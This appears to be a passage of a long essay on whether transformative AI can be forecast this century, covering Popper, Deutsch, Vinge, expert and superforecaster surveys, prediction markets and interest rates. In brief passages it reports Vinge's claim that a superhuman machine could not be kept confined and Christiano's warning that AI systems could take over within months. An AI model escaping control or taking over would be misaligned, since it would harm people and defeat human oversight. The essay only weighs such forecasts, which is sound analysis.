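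Detailed predictions about what happens after a technology is built have a much weaker record. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives the example of airships. People suggested them in the seventeenth century and flew one in the nineteenth, so the early enthusiasts were right that they could be built. But writers also predicted that airships would capture cities and sink navies. Airships turned out to be too fragile and slow for that, because of problems with frame strength and wind resistance that were hard to foresee before anyone had built one.

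## What about the future cannot be known in advance

Some thinkers argue that even the most skilled forecaster cannot predict parts of the future that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. In the seventeenth century, for example, nobody could have calculated how an airship's frame would behave in a storm, because the engineering didn't exist. More careful forecasters might still have avoided many of the failures in the historical record.

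### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version in *The Poverty of Historicism*. Historicism was his name for theories that claim to predict history from its laws or patterns, such as Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's own summary, which runs roughly as follows:

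1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can't be a theoretical science of history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism is aiming at something impossible.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper's reason for it is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow." Anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon run out of food but could not have known what people would later learn about producing it. Marx had a further problem, because capitalists could read his books and change their behaviour to prevent the revolution he predicted.

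Popper conceded that some social predictions survive, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A bigger gap in his argument is that, although nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, people can still know that there will be one. A government that orders a census knows it will learn the size of its population, though it doesn't yet know the number. Moore's law held for nearly fifty years, even though each doubling of the transistors on a chip needed inventions that nobody could have described beforehand.

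Some parts of history also depend less on new knowledge than others. The novelist who wrote about prediction in Scientific American recommends looking for "dominants", trends with so much momentum that they are nearly inevitable. In 1964 Asimov saw that more infants were surviving, food production was rising and the world's population was young, and he correctly expected population growth to put heavy pressure on the planet. Transformative AI suits this method much less well because it depends on new knowledge about as heavily as anything could. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who describes in detail how people will build it.

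But the argument doesn't support the confident view that transformative AI won't arrive. "Nobody will work out how to build it before 2100" is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge, and anyone who puts the chance of arrival at 1% is making that prediction with great confidence.

### Prediction and prophecy

In *Against Bayesianism*, Walker interviews the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, who distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation, one that people have criticised hard and that is difficult to change without spoiling it. A prophecy claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. Even the orbit of Mars is predictable only if nobody learns how to move the planet and decides to do so.

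Deutsch applies the test to himself. He knows of nothing in biology that sets a fixed limit on human lifespan, so he is willing to say that people could stop ageing from killing them. Saying that they will do it within a given number of years would be prophecy. By the same test, it is acceptable to claim that machines could do all scientific research, but not that they will do it by 2100.

His main example is energy. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could be a source of energy. Even if a magician had told the forecaster about nuclear power, the forecaster would have wrongly predicted that fossil fuels would fade away by the middle of the century and that there would be no global warming, because they would not have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people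 against nuclear energy.

This argument is persuasive about 1900 but less so about 1914, when Wells put atomic engines into a novel. By then physicists knew that atoms contained the energy, although Szilard didn't think of the chain reaction until 1933 and had no element that would sustain one until Hahn's discovery five years later. A forecaster in 1914 could therefore know that atomic power was a possibility, but not how to produce it. Forecasters of AI are in a similar position today, and in one respect a better one, since human brains already do science and nobody in 1914 had an atomic engine to look at. A forecaster in 1914 still couldn't know how people would respond to the invention, and Wells got that wrong.

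Deutsch goes further in a passage that Zender quotes from *The Beginning of Infinity*, saying that no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. That seems too strong. Tetlock's specialists on nuclear proliferation gave much higher probabilities to the countries that went on to acquire the bomb than to the others. Political decisions mattered a great deal over the 25 years their forecasts covered, and Deutsch counts political ideas as knowledge. Their task was easier than forecasting AI, because other countries already knew how to make a bomb.

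He doesn't strictly follow the rule himself. In the interview he praises *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which gave reasons why the Soviet system couldn't last and named a date that was only a few years off. The date was informative because the reasons were good. A predicted date for AI should be informative too if someone has a good explanation of what is still missing and how quickly people are supplying it. Much of the disagreement about timing is over whether anyone has such an explanation.

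### Vinge's wall

Popper and Deutsch doubt that anyone can foresee the invention. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought he could foresee it but not what came after. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, an event he called the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He thought science fiction writers had met this limit first, because they were finding "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations became unknowable within a few decades. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared people trying to imagine what lies beyond the Singularity to a flatworm trying to imagine opera.

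Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, mainly because computer hardware had been improving so steadily. That window is still open in late 2026. He also described what he would expect to see if he was wrong, which few forecasters do. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up".

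His claim that nobody can see past the wall is harder to accept as it stands, since much of his essay is about what lies past it. He argues that people couldn't keep a superhuman machine confined, that competition would defeat any law against building one, and that human extinction is possible. He also says we can "establish initial conditions" that make a good outcome more likely. If our models were worthless beyond that point, we couldn't tell a good starting condition from a bad one. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reports that he said in 2008 both that people are like goldfish trying to understand an interview and that what they do will matter to the outcome.

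A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the champion. But the beginner can still predict who will win, because they know the rules and what the champion is trying to do. With a superhuman machine, we would know some of the rules, such as the speed of light and the energy available from the sun, but we might not know its aims. So we can be fairly confident about the physical limits on what could happen, but not about what would happen within them.

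Vinge's wall, if it exists, is therefore a problem for the later steps of Karnofsky's case but hardly affects the first. Karnofsky thinks there is at least an even chance that whatever is in charge after transformative AI could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Nobody has a tested model of such a world, so it is hard to see what would justify choosing "at least one half" over one in ten, or what would justify an estimate as low as one in a million.

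The form AI will take is also hard to foresee. Many early researchers expected to program intelligence as a set of rules, which is not how today's systems work. Effort doesn't guarantee success either. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and had no way of knowing that chemistry could never do it. Effort is better evidence of eventual success when there is an independent reason to think the goal is possible, as there is for AI.

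### Whether the numbers mean anything

Someone could accept all this and still object to putting a probability on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did, raise this objection to estimates of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, considers how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic.

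Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, but there is no comparable set of past cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a tested theory of how people might lose control of AI. The remaining reason to trust an estimate would be the forecaster's track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could settle whether the estimate is reliable.

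Two hypothetical forecasters know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. The two differ on only 1% of events, and the penalty for each exaggeration is tiny. It would take about a trillion checked forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead on the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

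This is a very good objection to anyone who claims that their record shows the risk of extinction is 1% rather than one in a million. It is much weaker against a probability that transformative AI will arrive, where the competing figures are more like 20% and 67%. If a type of event happened two thirds of the time, about a dozen cases would usually be enough to show that a forecaster who said 67% was better than one who said 20%.

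It is hard to find a dozen events that are similar enough. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody should believe a brilliant election forecaster who predicts that aliens will land next year. They do think that skill at predicting clearly defined AI milestones has some value. They agreed with a 96% forecast on the site Metaculus of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but only because the question defined parity as performance in graduate exams, which they thought gave governments very little useful information.

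Their objection is also mainly about governments. A state that restricts what people may do has to give them reasons they could accept, and "some forecasters said 10%" is a poor reason. A reader who is only deciding what to believe doesn't have to give anyone such reasons.

### When the decision can't wait

Governments can't avoid the question by refusing to use numbers, because doing nothing is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) compares the problem with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. There were too few past launches to settle the matter, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price says that in such cases people have to work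 with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because there is nothing better.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on judgements of this kind. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. A reader replied under their essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would increase it.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that numbers make changes of opinion visible. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the site gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 28 January the figure was 45%, and on 11 February it jumped to 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and Al Jazeera ran an article called "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The example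 supports the use of probabilities, but the question was about the next year and forecasters could follow the news about Russian troops, so it doesn't show that anyone can do the same for 2100.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. Scott Alexander concludes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people object to this only because they do know something.

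People do know something about the future, but a probability of 50% would not be a safe way to express knowing nothing. Someone who knew nothing about whether AI will destroy the world, turn it into a paradise or do neither would have to give each outcome 50%, for a total of 150%. Complete ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability, and partial ignorance may not either.

### Using a range

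Some philosophers therefore allow imprecise credences, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a reader thinks the evidence supports anything from 20% to 70% for transformative AI by 2100. The reader would buy a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by then for less than $20, sell it for more than $70, and do neither in between. When new evidence comes in, the reader applies Bayes' rule to both ends of the range. A Bayes factor of 4 would turn 20% into 50% and 70% into about 90%.

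Even someone who thinks the future of AI is unknowable has to rule out probabilities of exactly 0 and 100% if evidence is going to matter. No finite Bayes factor changes a credence of exactly 0 or exactly 1, so someone who says "it could be anything from 0 to 100%" will still have that same range however much evidence they see.

Using a range can also make the reader miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose two tickets cost $40 each, and one pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2100 while the other pays $100 if it doesn't. The reader would pay at most $20 for one and $30 for the other, so they would refuse both, even though the pair would cost $80 and pay $100 either way. Anyone with a single credence would buy at least one. The reader can avoid this by looking at both offers together, but that takes more care than using one number.

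A range of probabilities is most useful for identifying which decisions depend on the disagreement. If a measure costs C and brings a benefit B only if transformative AI arrives, it is worth taking when the probability of its arrival is above C/B. The amounts below are invented.

| Decision | Effect | Worth it if the probability is | For a range of 20–70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire technical staff and require companies to report AI accidents | Costs $1 billion, worth $50 billion if transformative AI arrives | above 2% | Yes |
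| Rebuild the tax system so that it depends less on wages | Costs $40 billion, worth $100 billion if it arrives | above 40% | Unclear |
| Encourage companies to release powerful models for anyone to copy | Gains $30 billion if it doesn't arrive, loses $70 billion if it does | below 30% | Unclear |
| Stop saving for pensions because everyone will be rich | Gains $10 billion if it arrives, loses $90 billion if it doesn't | above 90% | No |

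More precise forecasting would help only with the two middle rows.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort real policies in a similar way, although they dislike the probabilities. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), lists policies that should help however AI develops, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. CFG's *AI Preparedness* identifies twenty options for Europe that perform well in all five of its scenarios. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), which Kapoor wrote with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade, also finds that the two camps largely agree on what to do in the near term.

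People who expect different futures disagree about measures that would help in one future and do harm in another. Making powerful models widely available would prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, but it could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Restricting access has the opposite risks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour cautious openness and readiness to change course. That is reasonable for rules a government can repeal, but less so for a model people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies.

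The answer also depends on how bad the harm would be. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude standard for acceptable risk, at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even 0.25% is 25,000 times that rate, so a government that trusted the experts' range at all would have to take the danger seriously. It would still need to know where in the range the true risk lay before deciding whether to halt AI development, because a halt would also give up the benefits.

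## Whether experts, forecasters or markets can settle the question

A reader who can't judge the case for transformative AI can ask what informed people think. Relying on specialists works well for bridges and heart operations because they have made many similar judgements and found out which were wrong. AI researchers know the technology, superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate, mostly short-term forecasts, and investors lose money when they are wrong. But none of these groups has ever checked a forecast of transformative AI against the result.

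### An expert panel in the spring of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel about AI. The panel started in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies. The panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026 appear in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

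The milestone was AGI, defined as a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, measured against human performance in 2025. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

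The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Quoting 2050 by itself leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts reach an even chance in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because medians from different people may not be consistent with each other. It is still very close to Karnofsky's 2021 forecast of about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

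The panel's milestone is not quite transformative AI, because it excludes physical work and because a system that cost five times as much as a person might change the world rather slowly. Another of the institute's questions comes closer. It used the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Together, that is a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%.

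The experts gave AI a better chance of matching agriculture's impact by 2040 than of doing every desk job by 2039. They may think, as Karnofsky does, that AI could transform the world without being good at everything. Or they may have given higher probabilities when asked about a dramatic scale than when given a strict definition. Some of the gap could also come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very confident people can raise an average.

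These answers came before most of the mathematical results that AI systems produced later in 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average expected level had already risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel would probably give earlier dates now, but it is hard to guess how much earlier.

### Wording that moves the answer by decades

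The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much their forecasts depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

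The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should be at most slightly later than the first. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys too, and they don't know the reason. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may have made full automation harder to believe in.

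AI researchers' answers to the two wordings imply opposite conclusions about whether full automation is more likely than not this century. A 50% chance by 2047 means well over 50% by 2100, while a 50% chance by 2116 means less than 50% by 2100. People on either side of the debate could therefore quote whichever answer supports their view.

The estimates also depended on the answer format. Half of the researchers named the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. On the question about tasks, the first group put the 50% mark 17 years ahead, and the second put it 34 years ahead. The published date of 2047 comes from giving both formats equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

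The date for all tasks moved 13 years closer in about a year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047. The dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year closer on average. It is odd to revise the date for all tasks so much while hardly changing the dates for particular ones. I suspect a change of mood after ChatGPT came out explains this, but the survey can't confirm it.

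The wording of a question has caused problems for the institute's panel too. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised a question that offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% probability. But someone who is certain that progress will be slow can still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

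Different kinds of forecast also disagree partly because they use different definitions of AGI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s, while the big survey, now three years old, puts it in 2047.

### How these groups have done on AI so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

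| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying each column gives the experts' forecasts a Bayes factor of about 65 over the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but they all depended on how quickly language models improved. If they amount to a single result, the factor is between 2 and 4.

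The experts' optimism may also have been lucky. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and this time the experts did worse. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may simply expect it to advance quickly, so their forecasts look good when it does.

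Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of predicting no change, or the rule of predicting that current trends will continue. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views about the risks up to 2100, so a reader can't settle the question by adopting the views of the best short-range forecasters.

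A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior and recruited largely through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. They predicted test scores well; for example, their median forecast on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. They were worse at predicting effects on the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

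People in that survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. According to Epoch AI, this can happen because two forecasters may agree about next year's test scores but disagree about whether high scores mean AI is close to replacing human workers. Correct predictions about test scores won't settle that disagreement, no matter how many there are.

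Longer forecasts have already gone wrong. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, but it took about three. AI also nearly reached the 2026 panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed. The median expert had predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate, and a new model had already reached 3.1 hours.

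These errors mostly make AI look further away than it was, but the errors of the 1950s and 1960s made it look closer. A reader who moves every predicted date closer to correct for the recent errors assumes that forecasters haven't already corrected for them.

The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. However, the questions closed within months. The evidence for superforecasters' advantage also comes from short-range questions. A 2015 study found that they could judge events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to learn how AI accuracy declines on less conventional questions. An AI's forecast for 2100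 is therefore another opinion with no track record at that range.

### Changes of mind in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). A major reason for the change was AI's progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

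In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to a reader who objected that Patel didn't have a real job that involved using AI all day, and that people who did weren't seeing any recursive self-improvement. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but thinks AI research resembles mathematics in having many results that a machine can check. AI could therefore become very good at research first and use that to improve at everything else. This answers the objection only if machines can check most of AI research, and specialists disagree about whether they can.

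Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027. They disagreed about whether AI could keep improving itself on a roughly fixed supply of chips and make ten years of progress in months. Erdil thought the evidence supported a 10–20% chance of this happening within three years, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

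Erdil, the sceptic in this conversation, gave an even chance by 2040, which leaves another sixty years in the century for AI to succeed. Unless Erdil thinks that AI will succeed soon or not at all, that implies a probability by 2100 well above Karnofsky's two thirds. The two guests probably held similar views about the century, though they disagreed widely about 2029.

According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of these changes of mind, Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause in development. Christiano helped develop the training of AI on human feedback. The round-up describes superintelligence in 2027 as a real possibility but warns against treating it as the expected outcome.

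Well-informed people also remain unconvinced. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on the blog Noahpinion, the novelist and futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued against an imminent intelligence explosion. The blog's introduction credits him with predicting the rise of cheap solar power and batteries long before most people understood it. Few people in this debate have a long-range forecasting success like that, although his concerned a different technology.

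### Reasons to discount each group

Several of the November statements followed a single report. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as does everyone who changed their mind because of the report, so those changes of mind are far from independent.

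*Quickly, There's No Time* adds that many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast their work was going. Forecasters who can tell that they will soon move their predicted dates for AI earlier should move them now. When people wait for their friends to change their minds first, their forecasts partly reflect what it has become respectable to say.

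Shared sources also limit how much a large survey can tell us. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then averaging n of them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.2, averaging 300 forecasts is only as informative as averaging about 5 independent ones (300/60.8). With 2,778 researchers the figure is still about 5, so surveying nine times as many people adds almost nothing. Nobody knows the true correlation for forecasts of transformative AI, but 0.2 seems low for people who read the same papers and use the same products.

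Self-selection affects every group. People who think AI is overrated are less likely to make a career of it, and much less likely to fill in a survey they found through a newsletter about AI. The institute's panel is less affected because it includes economists and policy researchers. Its first surveys found few differences between those groups and the computer scientists.

AI researchers may also lack the right expertise. Grace and colleagues say the people they surveyed are experts in AI, not in forecasting it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, raises the question of why AI experts should be able to foresee progress, since political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation. Its answer is that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long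 periods. That is a good reason to trust researchers about trends in their field, but not about how those trends will affect the economy.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and argue that the disagreement is mostly not technical. People disagree about whether intelligence needs biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology in general keeps accelerating. A computer scientist has no special authority on the last two questions, and a historian of technology might have more. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the split between AI optimists and pessimists to temperament, explaining his own worry by saying he is "mildly depressed".

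Employees of AI companies have a financial interest that may bias their predictions, but the effect is hard to measure. Suppose they would predict transformative AI 90% of the time if it were coming and 70% of the time if it weren't. Their prediction would then have a Bayes factor of only about 1.3. If one of them doubted it, the factor would be 0.10/0.30, or a third, so the doubt would be stronger evidence against transformative AI than the prediction is for it. These percentages are invented, but some employees do have doubts. *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who were sceptical of METR's findings, partly because of the missing data and partly because Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models were improving.

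Sceptics have interests too. An academic who has spent years calling AI overrated would be embarrassed to stop, and an economist who predicts explosive growth risks more ridicule than one who fails to foresee it.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors' opinions are worth a look because mistakes cost them money. If people expect to be far richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend now. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save either. Both beliefs should push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. A standard formula in growth theory is:

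real interest rate = impatience + a × expected growth

Here, *a* measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With impatience at 1% and *a* equal to 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH*. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They concluded from low long-term real interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether wonderful or disastrous, within about thirty years. Anyone who did expect it had to believe the market was badly wrong.

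The rise in rates can be estimated from a bond that pays $100 in T years. Assume the payment will be worthless to its owner if transformative AI has arrived by then, because the owner will be either dead or so rich that $100 doesn't matter. If the chance of that is p, buyers should pay only (1 − p) times as much for the bond as they otherwise would. The lower price raises its yearly return by about −ln(1 − p)/T. This is an upper limit, since the payment would usually keep some value.

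| Chance of transformative AI before the bond pays | Rise in the ten-year rate, in percentage points | Rise in the thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

The interest-rate test is strong against the boldest forecasts but weak against moderate ones. If investors were 90% sure that AI would transform the world within ten years, ten-year real rates could be more than 20 percentage points higher, and they have not risen nearly that much. A 20% chance within thirty years adds at most 0.7 points, which is easy to miss. Ten-year real rates in the United States rose from about −1% in late 2021 to above 2% in the autumn of 2023, but the central bank was fighting inflation at the time, and nobody can say how much of the rise, if any, was due to AI.

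Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to get around this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at the weeks around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates tended to fall, whereas the theory predicts they would have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth or disaster.

There are good reasons not to rely on interest rates to judge whether transformative AI is coming. Someone who thinks rates are too low can bet on a rise, but may have to wait ten years and lose money in the meantime. The winnings may also be worth little if transformative AI arrives. So the few people who expect it have little incentive to push rates up. AI could also lower rates for a time, if people who fear for their jobs save more or if most of the gains go to rich owners who save most of their income. Low rates are mainly evidence that most people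 with money aren't planning for transformative AI, and many of them may never have thought about it.

The test also covers only part of this century. The US government's longest inflation-protected bonds last thirty years, so their prices can't show what investors expect between the late 2050s and 2100.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events directly, have a similar difficulty. If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, $100 at the end of 2100 is worth about $5.50 today. Unless the market paid interest on the stake, even a trader who was certain that transformative AI would arrive by then would pay no more than about $5.50 for a ticket that paid $100 if it did. The price would depend more on interest rates than on how likely traders thought transformative AI was.

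### How far to defer

Grace and colleagues concede that there are no established methods for judging the future of AI well. An 80% probability from their profession or the institute's panel doesn't mean the same as one from weather forecasters.

The panel's answer still has some value. Readers can average it with their own, weighting it by how much they trust the panel, as they would with an argument that might be unsound. Someone who would otherwise say 20%, roughly Davidson's starting estimate, and gives the panel's 80% a weight of one quarter ends up at 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%, or 35%. A weight of one half gives 50%. Even a reader who would otherwise say zero could stay at 1% only by giving the panel a weight of no more than 1 in 80. A weight that small is hard to justify for several hundred specialists and proven forecasters, even if they are worth only about five independent opinions.

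For a reader who has no view of the arguments, I would put the weight closer to a quarter than a half, because of the wording effects and the shared sources.

The panel's opinion deserves less weight from readers who have already studied the arguments. Many of the panelists have read Cotra, Davidson and their critics, so a reader who raises their credence because of those reports, and raises it again because the panelists agree with them, counts the same reports twice. The panel's opinion adds most where its members know something the reader doesn't, such as how well AI systems perform in their own work.

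## What recent AI progress says about a claim for the whole century

Companies and testing groups now publish AI results every few weeks, so readers can follow progress without relying on panels. It is harder to tell what a result from 2026 implies about 2100.

People can test a long-range claim early if some near-term event is more likely under that claim than under rival views. If AI had a 60% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by 2026 under one view and a 15% chance under a rival view, a solution by then would favour the first view by a Bayes factor of 4. People should state these probabilities before the event, because afterwards both sides can usually explain it.

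A test can easily fail to distinguish between the views. The 2025 forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed was partly meant to track a worldview in which automated AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities, but people who held that worldview and people who doubted it scored about equally well.

### Two views and what they led people to expect

People who expect rapid progress think AI will keep improving exponentially, take over much of AI research and then change the world within years. The best-known alternative view is Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be normal in their sense and still matter a lot.

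They expect the effects to be slow because an invention has to pass through several stages. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lists four: new methods are developed, products are built on them, early users adopt the products, and people and organisations later adapt. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. He sees a big gap between methods and products, and says that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

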